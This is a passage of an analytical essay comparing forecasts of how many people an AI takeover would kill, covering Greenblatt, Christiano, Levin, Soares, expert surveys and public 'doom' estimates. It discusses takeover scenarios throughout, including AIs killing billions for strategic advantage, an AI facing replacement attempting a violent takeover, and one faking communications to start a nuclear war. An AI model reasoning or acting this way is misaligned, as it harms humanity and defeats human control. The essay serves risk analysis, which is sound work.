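Greenblatt later became less optimistic. In a comment written between 28 September 2025 and 7 January 2026, he gave about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. At Ord's rate, giving up one ten-billionth would allow a delay of about six months. Greenblatt thinks sheltering people would probably take a month or less, so six months would be enough for that, but it might not be enough to preserve the Earth.

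He put the chance that trade would give an AI reason to spend the same amount at about 75%, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody else offers it more for some other outcome. If both conditions always held, and care and trade were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84%, almost the same as before. If both conditions held only half the time, and trade otherwise provided no motive, the chance would fall to 59%.

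Greenblatt didn't say how likely the conditions were, but he thought it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted something nearly as bad for people as death. He was answering a commenter who thought aliens could want so many different things that their wishes were unlikely to match those of people alive today.

The same commenter noticed that Greenblatt's optimism about care and about trade might both come from a belief that kindness comes naturally to many kinds of minds. The commenter didn't consider this quite double counting, but suggested that Greenblatt would have to lower both numbers if he changed his mind about kindness. Greenblatt agreed that the two were correlated. He would expect less from both trading partners and AIs if he thought that humans, after reflection, wouldn't care at all about rescuing other humans who wanted to stay alive.

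Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster considers two views of kindness equally likely:

| | Kindness is common among minds | Kindness is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of enough care | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that trade provides a motive | 95% | 55% |
| Chance of at least one motive | 98% | 60% |
| Chance that restraint works, if a motive fails 15% of the time | 83% | 51% |
| Expected deaths in the simplified model | 43% | 65% |

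The average chances of care and trade are still 35% and 75%, but the chance of at least one motive is now 79%, compared with 84% if they were independent. Trade is a less useful backup if it tends to be missing when care is. The correlation therefore raises expected deaths, whereas the correlation between dangers in the earlier examples lowered them. It also makes the forecast more sensitive to a single belief. Someone who became convinced that kindness was rare would have to raise the expected toll from about 54% to 65%, even though the lack of kindness wouldn't directly affect Greenblatt's guess about killing for advantage.

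In the same comment, Greenblatt raised the chance that rapid industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something similarly bad to them, to about 35%. He originally estimated a 25% chance that it would kill a high fraction of people. He also gave a 25% chance of effective extinction.

Greenblatt didn't publish a new total or make clear whether the 25% was his estimate for extinction from industry alone or from every cause. If it was for industry alone, that estimate has risen from 15%, and keeping his other guesses the same gives about a 32% chance of extinction from all causes and an expected toll of about 56%. If it was for every cause, his estimate of the overall chance of extinction hasn't changed, but the expected toll still rises to about 55%.

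## Why do forecasters' numbers differ so much?

Greenblatt wrote down the guesses behind his forecast, but most forecasters publish only one or two probabilities. Forecasters often differ in what they count as a bad outcome and in what they assume has already happened. For example, the same person can, without contradiction, give a much higher chance of extinction if AI takes over than if anybody builds superintelligence.

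### Christiano's list

In 2023 Christiano listed his probabilities for several outcomes that people kept confusing with one another, after some listeners misinterpreted a few numbers he had quoted on a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI that humans build takes over | 15% |
| AI that humans build doesn't take over, but smarter AI that it builds later does | 7% |
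| Either kind of takeover | 22% |
| A takeover kills most people within ten years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Something else, such as a more destructive war, kills most people in that time | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Humanity irreversibly ruins its future by any route | 46% |

Christiano's "probability of doom" could be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the definition. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% and the 15%. One reader, who put the chance of an irreversibly ruined future at 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

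Dividing 11 by 22 gives a 50% chance that a takeover kills most people. But the 22% includes takeovers at any later date, while the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI. If two of the 22 percentage points were for takeovers after those ten years, the figure would be 11 divided by 20, or 55%. If all seven points for takeovers by later AI were for that period, it would be 11 divided by 15, or 73%. Christiano told a reader that he expected almost all the risk of takeover to fall within the ten years, so 55% is the better guide to his view. The calculation also leaves out people who die after the ten years because of a takeover within them.

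Christiano defined "most" as more than half, and said his probability of most people dying was fairly close to the average share he expected to die. His list therefore implies that he expected an AI takeover to kill 50% of people or a little more, on average, which is close to Greenblatt's forecast.

This agreement means less than it seems to, because the numbers are so rough. Christiano said that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. If his figures for takeover and for deaths each moved up or down by a third, the chance that a takeover kills most people could be anywhere from 25% to 100%. Another forecaster replied to Christiano's list with a 24% chance of takeover, and thought many people would live reasonable lives in about half of such cases. He noticed that his view was similar to Christiano's,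 but guessed that this mostly showed how little information such numbers carry.

Christiano expected survivors mainly because he thought AI systems would care about people a small amount, whether through ordinary morality, untidy values or acausal trade. Someone who agreed with him about the risk of takeover but rejected that reasoning would have to raise the 11% toward 22%.

### Greenblatt's earlier figures

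Greenblatt was more pessimistic in 2023. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if so, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which made extinction about 33% likely. When a reader asked why the first figure was so high, given his arguments for survival, he said his estimate that day was closer to one-third. He later edited the comment to give a 40% chance that more than half of people would die and a 20% chance that more than 99% would.

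These thresholds don't determine an average, but they limit it. In the revised version, expected fatalities are lowest if the takeovers in each range kill as few people as the range allows:

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.30.

They are highest, at about 70%, if the takeovers in each range kill as many as it allows.

| Given takeover | First version, 2023 | Revised version | Notes for Redwood Research, 2025 |
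|---|---|---|---|
| More than 99% of people die | 50% | 20% | not given |
| Everyone dies | 33% | at most 20% | 25% |
| Expected fatalities | 50% to 99% | 30% to 70% | about 50% |

Greenblatt more than halved his estimate of the chance of near-total death when he revised the comment, but his expected death toll could have been the same in the first version and in 2025. His estimate of the chance of extinction rose from at most 20% to 25%, which may also be partly due to a change in definition. In 2023 he didn't count an AI as killing people if it let everyone live a normal lifespan but ended human civilization afterwards. Under his 2025 definition, that could count as extinction.

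His reasons in 2023 already included both care and trade. He expected AIs to be slightly cooperative or kind, and thought aliens might pay to keep people alive. But he also worried that an AI might not consider trade until it was too late, and that future humans or aliens might not see people alive now as especially important morally. He first thought a war between AIs and humanity was unlikely to kill more than 99% of people, but later said this was unclear.

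### Levin's case for few deaths or nearly all

Levin published his estimate in 2026, partly in answer to Greenblatt. He gives a 29% chance of near-total death, 8% of partial death and 63% of almost no deaths. He puts expected fatalities given takeover at 89%, and seems to count none of the 63% as takeovers. Changing the average toll of the partial outcomes could move the 89% only between 79% and almost 100%. Including takeovers with almost no deaths could move it much further. If they made up 29 of the 63 percentage points, expected fatalities would fall to 50%, the same as Greenblatt's figure. Levin attributes the outcomes with few deaths to a superintelligence that is either constrained enough or aligned well enough. A constrained AI hasn't taken over, but an AI aligned well enough to spare people could still seize power against its developers' intentions, which would be a takeover under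 Greenblatt's definition.

The two forecasters also disagree about the distribution of possible death tolls. Levin expects very few middling tolls, partly by analogy with airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody. Of those that do kill people, about half kill everybody on board, and only a small minority kill a share such as 35% or 50%. Few combinations of speed and angle produce an impact that half the passengers survive. Similarly, Levin thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity.

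A forecaster's number also depends on which cases it averages. Suppose 90 of 100 accidents kill nobody, five kill everyone on board and five kill a tenth of those on board. The average share killed is 55% in fatal accidents but only 5.5% in all accidents. Levin's 89% is like the average for fatal accidents, while Greenblatt's 50% is like the average for all accidents.

One weakness of the airliner analogy is that everyone on board goes through the same impact, whereas people are scattered across the world and a takeover could take years. Disasters that spread through large populations often kill an intermediate share. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people.

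Levin would presumably reply that the plague wasn't growing more capable. He notes that for thousands of years nobody could destroy a city center all at once, but within a few decades of Hiroshima humans could do it tens of thousands of times over. A superintelligence might pass as quickly from being unable to kill everyone to being able to do so many times over. That is a good reason to expect a short time between those two stages. It is weaker evidence about what the AI would intend, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

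Levin argues that an AI would kill billions as a by-product of its industry and leave the rest alive only if it had a very particular level of concern for people. It would have to care enough to disempower people without killing them, which would probably take more resources, but not enough to mind killing billions through its industry afterwards. He expects human resistance to end in either the AI's defeat or human extermination.

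But an AI could kill billions while taking power and protect the survivors later, and this would not require its concern for people to fall within a narrow range. By Greenblatt's estimate and Ord's rate of loss, sheltering everyone would delay the AI by a month and lose it about 17 trillionths of its resources. Suppose that mass killing would raise its chance of victory by one percentage point. An AI willing to give up more than 17 trillionths of its prospects to keep people alive, but less than 1%, would carry out the killing and then shelter whoever was left. The top of that range is nearly 600 million times the bottom. The number of deaths would depend on how many people the AI needed to kill to win, and Levin may be right that this would usually be very few or nearly everyone.

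Levin adds that forecasters shouldn't assume a rogue superintelligence would be perfectly rational. He imagines one running a high-energy physics experiment whose results overturn its understanding of the world and lead it to try to kill everyone, even if it would lose a lot and put itself at great risk. If such breakdowns are common, calculations about distant galaxies are a poor guide to what an AI would do. But breakdowns don't obviously make extinction more likely, since an irrational AI might also lose interest before it had killed everyone, or protect people for reasons that made no sense.

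Others share his belief that a partial catastrophe would be unstable. One commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* dismissed every scenario between full human survival and extinction, arguing that those who are powerless, worthless and in the way of the powerful "just end up dead".

Levin describes his 89% as arithmetically closer to Yudkowsky and Soares but geometrically closer to Greenblatt. The geometric comparison makes sense when applied to the share of people who survive. Greenblatt expects about 50% to survive on average, which is less than five times Levin's figure of about 11%. If Yudkowsky and Soares expected 1% to survive, Levin's figure would be 11 times theirs.

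### The book as a forecast

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* starts from a different condition, that someone builds superintelligence, and doesn't assume that the system takes over. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the book's argument as the claim that human extinction would follow if anyone built superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to defend both a takeover and the deaths that would follow.

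If extinction can come only through a takeover, then

chance of extinction if built = chance of takeover if built × chance of extinction given takeover.

The result can be 95% only if both chances on the right are at least 95%. Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction given takeover at 25%, so the result couldn't exceed 25% even if a takeover were certain. Evidence that AI is hard to control therefore can't settle Greenblatt's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, whose position also requires an AI in power to have almost no effective reason to keep people alive.

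Some of the remaining gap comes from what Soares counts as death. In his replies to Christiano under the 2023 essay, he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, much as people who preserved nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He counted that outcome as the AI killing us. Greenblatt would also count people as dead if the AI killed them and built imitations, but not necessarily if it altered living people.

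Soares also said he wasn't confidently ruling out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He saw no need to mention such possibilities every time he warned that people would die, since most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers. If aliens bought scans of everyone's brains and revived the people, his warning that everyone would die could still be accurate in his sense, while Greenblatt would count no permanent deaths. These definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because Soares also considered such rescues relatively implausible.

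Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state its position less strongly. They write that permanent disempowerment "would plausibly lead to human extinction", and they argue for an international halt even if the risk of extinction is only 10%.

### What the surveys measured

Surveys include many more people, but few ask about takeover. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the AI forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts debated superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute's newer panel reported its results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) asked 272 experts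 to rate 24 kinds of risk.

| Survey | What it measured | Result | Any view on restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: 2,778 researchers, October 2023 | Outcomes as bad as human extinction | 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance | No |
| Persuasion Tournament: AI experts, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 12% | Only in written arguments |
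| | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | Median 3% | |
| Persuasion Tournament: superforecasters, 2022 | The same two outcomes | Medians 2.13% and 0.38% | Only in written arguments |
| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | No |
| *Prioritizing Risks from AI*: 272 experts, 2026 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible harm to civilization, within five years | More than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks | No |
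| *Quick polls on AGI doom*: December 2025 | Mass loss of life if someone builds human-level AI | Median 15% among 12 people | In some comments |

None of these results is an estimate of how many people would die if an AI took over. A forecaster who gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction may consider a takeover unlikely, expect a takeover to spare people, or think advanced AI is far off. The survey of researchers can't separate extinction from disempowerment, as the person who ran the December 2025 polls pointed out. Its answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues found this surprising, because the two questions describe nearly the same event. The survey's latest published answers are from 2023, and AI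 Impacts' *FAQ* describes the results of a 2024 round as still to come.

The tournament comes closest to estimating the death toll, because it asked the same people about large catastrophes and about extinction. Dividing the experts' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. For superforecasters, the figure is 18%. By Levin's figures, more than three-quarters of the outcomes that kill over 1% of people would kill nearly everyone. The comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians may not match any individual's belief and the thresholds differ. Even so, the tournament's forecasters don't seem to share Levin's view that partial catastrophes are rare.

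Greenblatt's chance of extinction given takeover is also a quarter, but this is a coincidence because the two figures cover different events. The tournament's catastrophes could include mass killing by people using AI as a weapon, and they exclude takeovers in which few people die.

Some of the tournament's participants argued that an AI would have no ill intent, would look for resources in space, or would have little reason to make the great effort to kill the millions who live in very remote places. Others replied that it might use up what people need to survive, cool the planet until nobody could live on it, or fight other AIs with humans caught in between. These arguments touch on indifference and strategic killing but barely address whether an AI would give up resources to keep people alive, which has been the main issue between Christiano and Soares.

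After the tournament, the organizers asked how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if AI that could fully replace human labor arrived by 2070. The experts' median was 6%, up from 2% for the same group without that condition, and the superforecasters' was 1%, up from 0.225%. Even people who assumed very capable AI usually considered extinction unlikely, but their answers don't show how much of this was because they thought a takeover was unlikely and how much was because they thought humanity would survive one.

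Months of debate did little to bring the two groups closer to agreement, and few people changed their minds despite payments for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organizers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, which may mean they were better forecasters or only that they understood the other superforecasters well.

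The form of a question can matter even more than its wording. When researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a million, the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because they had thought more about the subject or had more practice with probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large would change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

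Experts on the 2026 panel disagreed about whether an AI disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. That expectation is about how people would respond before losing control, not how an AI in power would treat them.

The 272 experts used a much lower threshold of a million deaths, or about one in every 8,300 people alive, and financial losses alone would also qualify. The University of Queensland (2026), whose researchers ran the study with a group at MIT, described the result as at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Herb Scribner, 2026), an article about human extinction, includes a chart from this study in which dangerous AI capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%. A reader could easily mistake that figure for the chance of mass death, although a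 "catastrophe" in the study need not kill anyone.

The December 2025 polls had far too few respondents to represent any wider group. They are useful mainly because their author explained his own estimate of 15%. He thought keeping the Earth from overheating would delay an AI by about a month, and that the AI would probably care enough about the species that created it to accept that delay. He worried more about impatient AIs and wars between them. He also thought an AI facing replacement within a year might attempt a violent takeover despite poor odds, while one that had escaped could wait and would be less likely to need violence. His reasoning is close to Greenblatt's and Christiano's, so his number isn't independent support for theirs.

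### Public statements about "doom"

Well-known figures usually give a single number, and Scribner notes that some of them mean extinction by it, while others also include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99% and Elon Musk about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% in August 2026 and added that anyone offering such estimates was "just making a wild guess". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25% for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could happen without most people dying.

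The blogger Scott Alexander is more specific. In *My AI Opinions*, he considers the first AIs that humanity could no longer stop if they wanted to eliminate it, and gives a 20% chance that they would want to. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that its potential is permanently curtailed anyway, for instance by a dictatorship or a nuclear war. The two together come to

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%,

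almost the same as Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly ruined future. Alexander's 20% is a forecast of motive, and it depends partly on restraint. He hopes training might produce something like a workaholic who still wouldn't commit murder to earn an extra dollar. If companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged, he would raise the 20% to 50%.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids the ambiguity by counting only extinction. He is too uncertain to defend any particular position, but mentions that a 30% chance of extinction within five years is "not an extreme position" in some circles. He also calculates that lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. His calculation leaves out deaths in takeovers that humanity survives.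 If Greenblatt's estimates are right, achieving the same reduction by preventing takeovers would require lowering the chance of takeover by 0.4 points, which would save about 17 million lives on average.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He judged current models to be low-risk. His estimate is clearer than most because it is specifically about extinction, but we can't tell from it whether he thinks an AI in power might spare people. Suppose the chance is exactly 10% and comes entirely from takeovers. Someone who believes every takeover kills everyone must then put the chance of a takeover at 10%, and expects 10% of humanity to die on average. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures, in which a quarter of takeovers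 cause extinction and the average takeover kills half of humanity, must put the chance of a takeover at 40%, and expects 20% of humanity to die on average. The second person is more hopeful about AI's restraint but expects twice as many deaths.

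## Does it matter whether half or all of humanity would die?

Greenblatt and Christiano both think the size of the death toll should change few decisions. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that people probably shouldn't act very differently if they conclude that a takeover would kill 25% of humanity rather than 90%, or that it has a 10% chance of causing extinction rather than 90%. Christiano, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, calls the chance of billions of deaths unacceptably high whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. Both also care about what humanity could become, which a takeover could ruin without killing anyone.

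Soares expects far more deaths than either of them, but he agrees that the exact fate of any survivors matters little compared with who controls the rest of the universe. The death toll can still affect some decisions, and it matters a great deal for what campaigners can honestly tell the public.

### When would the toll change a decision?

A measure worth taking to prevent a low death toll is also worth taking to prevent a high one, so the size of the toll matters only for measures whose costs and benefits are fairly close. The podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* gives a way to compare costs and benefits without placing any value on the distant future. US government agencies will spend up to $4 million to save a citizen's life, which puts the loss of all Americans at $1,300 trillion.

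By that standard, making a takeover one percentage point less likely would be worth about $3 trillion to the United States if a takeover killed 25% of people, and about $12 trillion if it killed 90%. A safety program that achieved this for $100 billion would be well worth its cost in either case. The death toll would affect whether to fund such a program only if it cost between $3 trillion and $12 trillion.

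A long delay in building advanced AI could be that bad, partly because AI might save many lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure all diseases and reverse aging. If it could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths.

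Suppose that the delay would also make a takeover one percentage point less likely. If a takeover would kill everyone, the delay saves 83 million lives on average, more than it loses. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, the delay saves only about 42 million. Someone who counted nothing but deaths would therefore favor the delay only if they expected a takeover to kill more than about 75% of people. But if the delay made a takeover four percentage points less likely, they would favor it even if they expected a takeover to kill 25% of people.

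### How does the answer depend on values?

Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist later. Most people probably fall somewhere in between. Let *D* be the share of people a takeover kills, and let *F* be the value of keeping control of the long-run future, on a scale where the lives of everyone now alive are worth 1. Then

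loss from a takeover = *D* + *F*.

| Value of controlling the future (*F*) | Loss if everyone is spared | Loss if half die | Loss if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000.5 | 1,001 |

If *F* is zero, a takeover that spares everyone is no loss, and one that kills half of humanity is a catastrophe. If *F* is 1,000, killing half of humanity makes the takeover only 0.05% worse. The middle row fits Christiano's 2023 guess that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He thought even a larger gap would matter less in practice than whether people believed a takeover could happen.

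These values can also reverse how people rank outcomes. For example, humanity might have to choose between defeating an AI in a war that kills half of all people and surrendering to it and being spared. The war counts as a loss of 0.5 and surrender as a loss of *F*, so people should prefer to fight only if their *F* is above 0.5. If humanity had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, and half of all people would die whether it won or lost, fighting would make sense only for someone whose *F* was above 5.

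The formula counts only whether living people survive a takeover, but they may have more at stake. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if medicine kept their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. Someone killed in a takeover would then lose about 1,400 years of expected life, and someone spared but denied the medicine would lose about 1,360. If only years of life count, a takeover that spared everyone but withheld the medicine could therefore be 97% as bad as one that killed everyone. If the AI shared the medicine, survivors would lose none of those years. So even on a person-affecting view, how the AI treated survivors could matter more than how many there were.

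Bostrom uses the same figures to compare launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. In this very simple model, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone at once is below 97%. This result is not a recommendation. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and his more detailed models often favor waiting for AI to become safer.

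Two forecasts with the same expected toll can also differ in how bad they are. One disaster might be certain to kill half of humanity, while another has a 50% chance of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one. Someone who wants humanity to continue has a reason to prefer the first, because it is sure to leave people who can have children. After a takeover, though, those children would live only as long as the AI allowed it.

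### Is "everyone dies" an honest warning?

In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) explained why its warnings are so blunt. It wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it believes policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". It also argues that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that many people at other organizations privately agree with MIRI but soften the message in public.

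Shulman had already objected to this kind of warning in 2023, in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Someone who tells them they will almost certainly die, while believing that many would survive, could therefore frighten them into supporting a cause they would otherwise care less about. He compared this with climate activists falsely claiming that missing the next emissions target would soon kill all of humanity. He thought Soares had particular reason to check the claim, because it pushes people toward what Soares already wants for the sake of the long-run future.

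Soares replied that every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would call death, even if aliens later revived people from stored scans. In his exchange with Christiano that year, he added that most people he meets doubt that an upload would really be them. He accepted that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people care mainly about themselves and their families, and guessed that they would change their minds on reflection.

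The last point doesn't answer Shulman. People who hear a warning will act on the values they have now, and they can't judge the warning well if it misstates the danger to their children. Soares's point about uploads and alien rescue is stronger, since many listeners would share his view of death. But it doesn't cover an AI that keeps people physically alive in shelters or on a livable Earth, a possibility that Greenblatt and Christiano take seriously.

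Whether "everyone dies" is an honest summary therefore depends mostly on what the speaker believes. It is fair if they think survival very unlikely, but misleading if they accept Greenblatt's figures. Soares told Christiano he was somewhat persuaded that leaving out even the possibility of stored and revived minds could mislead people. He considered adding a footnote about it, though he didn't think the possibility very comforting.

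Christiano also had a practical objection to insisting that everyone would certainly die. He thought it added little to the case against a takeover and drew people into arguments where they looked unreasonable. Another participant worried, conversely, that people told an AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and might otherwise be kind may imagine the other 50% as a small utopia. Christiano's estimate did not imply this, because survivors could still live badly. On either side's estimates, it would be accurate to warn that a takeover could kill billions of people, might kill everyone, and would leave any survivors without control of their future.

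### Saving lives without preventing a takeover

Some measures could lower the death toll even if they didn't stop an AI from eventually taking power. Better defenses against new diseases, for example, would limit the deaths from a failed takeover attempt that caused a pandemic, and would be useful even if no AI ever tried to seize power. A commenter on the notes for Redwood Research worried that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking communications between people, so more secure launch procedures might also save lives.

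How much effort these measures deserve depends on *F*. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover that would kill half of humanity on average, and that better defenses would reduce the toll to 44%. The defenses would save about 100 million lives on average. To someone who counts only people now alive, that is as good as making a takeover 2.4 percentage points less likely. The equivalent reduction is about 1.3 points if *F* is 0.43, and about a thousandth of a point if *F* is 1,000. People who care mostly about the distant future would therefore put nearly all their effort into preventing takeovers, unless the defenses took very little effort or also helped prevent takeovers.

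Some ways of reducing deaths could make a takeover more likely. One participant in the debate over AI kindness suggested training AIs to be patient, since a patient AI loses almost nothing by pausing to protect people. But impatient AIs have less reason to seize power, so training for patience might make takeovers less deadly but more likely. Suppose it cut a takeover's average death toll from 50% to 30% of humanity while raising the chance of a takeover from 20% to 25%. Expected deaths would fall from 10% of humanity to 7.5%, but the chance of losing the future would rise by a quarter. By the formula, the change is an improvement only for someone whose *F* is below 0.5.

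Developers could also try to make AIs care slightly about people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that it is almost as hard to make even a tiny amount of care last as an AI becomes far more capable as it is to align the AI with human aims. If so, developers who could do it could probably prevent the takeover as well. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes asked whether alignment should be fairly easy if slight care is common, since developers would only have to strengthen it. Either argument, if correct, leaves little reason for a separate program aimed at slight care, though strengthening a small preference until it outweighs an AI's other aims could be much harder than creating it.

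Another objection is that talk of mercy might make people complacent, a concern Greenblatt shares to some extent. In his 2023 comments on why AIs might keep people alive, he called it "totally insane" to depend on this or to think it made the situation acceptable. Another commenter there thought hoping for rescue by kind aliens amounted to giving up, because the outcome would hardly depend on anything people do now. That criticism applies less to Matolcsi's proposal, which depends on people promising in advance to reward an AI that spares them.

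Nobody in these discussions offered evidence that lower estimates make people complacent, and a forecast of four billion deaths is still alarming. Even if lower estimates did make people complacent, campaigners who hid them would be doing what Shulman warned against. They could instead explain that predicting an AI's restraint means guessing about a system nobody has built, and that people could not enforce that restraint after a takeover.
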